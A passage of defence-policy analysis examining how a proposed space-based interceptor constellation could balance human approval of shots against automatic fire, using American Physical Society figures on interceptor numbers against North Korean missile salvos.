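Guetlein's sliding scale makes more physical sense if the constellation is large. By the American Physical Society's figures, 16,000 interceptors could counter ten Hwasong-18s launched together if they fired automatically, or four with a 30-second pause. Against Hwasong-15s, 4,000 interceptors could counter ten automatically, or seven with the pause. A constellation built for a big attack therefore has time for a pause against a small one. Operators could require human approval while only a few missiles were in the air and switch to automatic fire when more appeared. Most harmless launches involve a single rocket, so a person would review the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong.

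This version of the scale depends on the number of missiles in flight rather than on someone's judgement that a crisis has begun, so it avoids part of the alert-level problem. But an attacker could launch three or four missiles first and the rest half a minute later, and the time spent approving the early shots would leave the defence short of interceptors for the full salvo.

A small first constellation would lose this advantage, because one sized for automatic fire at a single Hwasong-18 has no extra interceptors to make up for the time an officer takes to decide. Guetlein's two assurances, a modest first threat and full human approval, would then conflict in the boost phase, unless the first stage of deployment had no boost-phase interceptors in orbit or the Pentagon accepted gaps in coverage.

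Requiring an officer to confirm each shot in flight could also reconcile the two accounts, since a human would be in the loop for every hit but not every launch. Guetlein has not said publicly whether he would count that as "100% human-in-the-loop". He also has not published the release time, fly-out velocity and number of interceptors that would let outsiders check the promise. He says he keeps the architecture from the public to avoid giving adversaries "a heads up".
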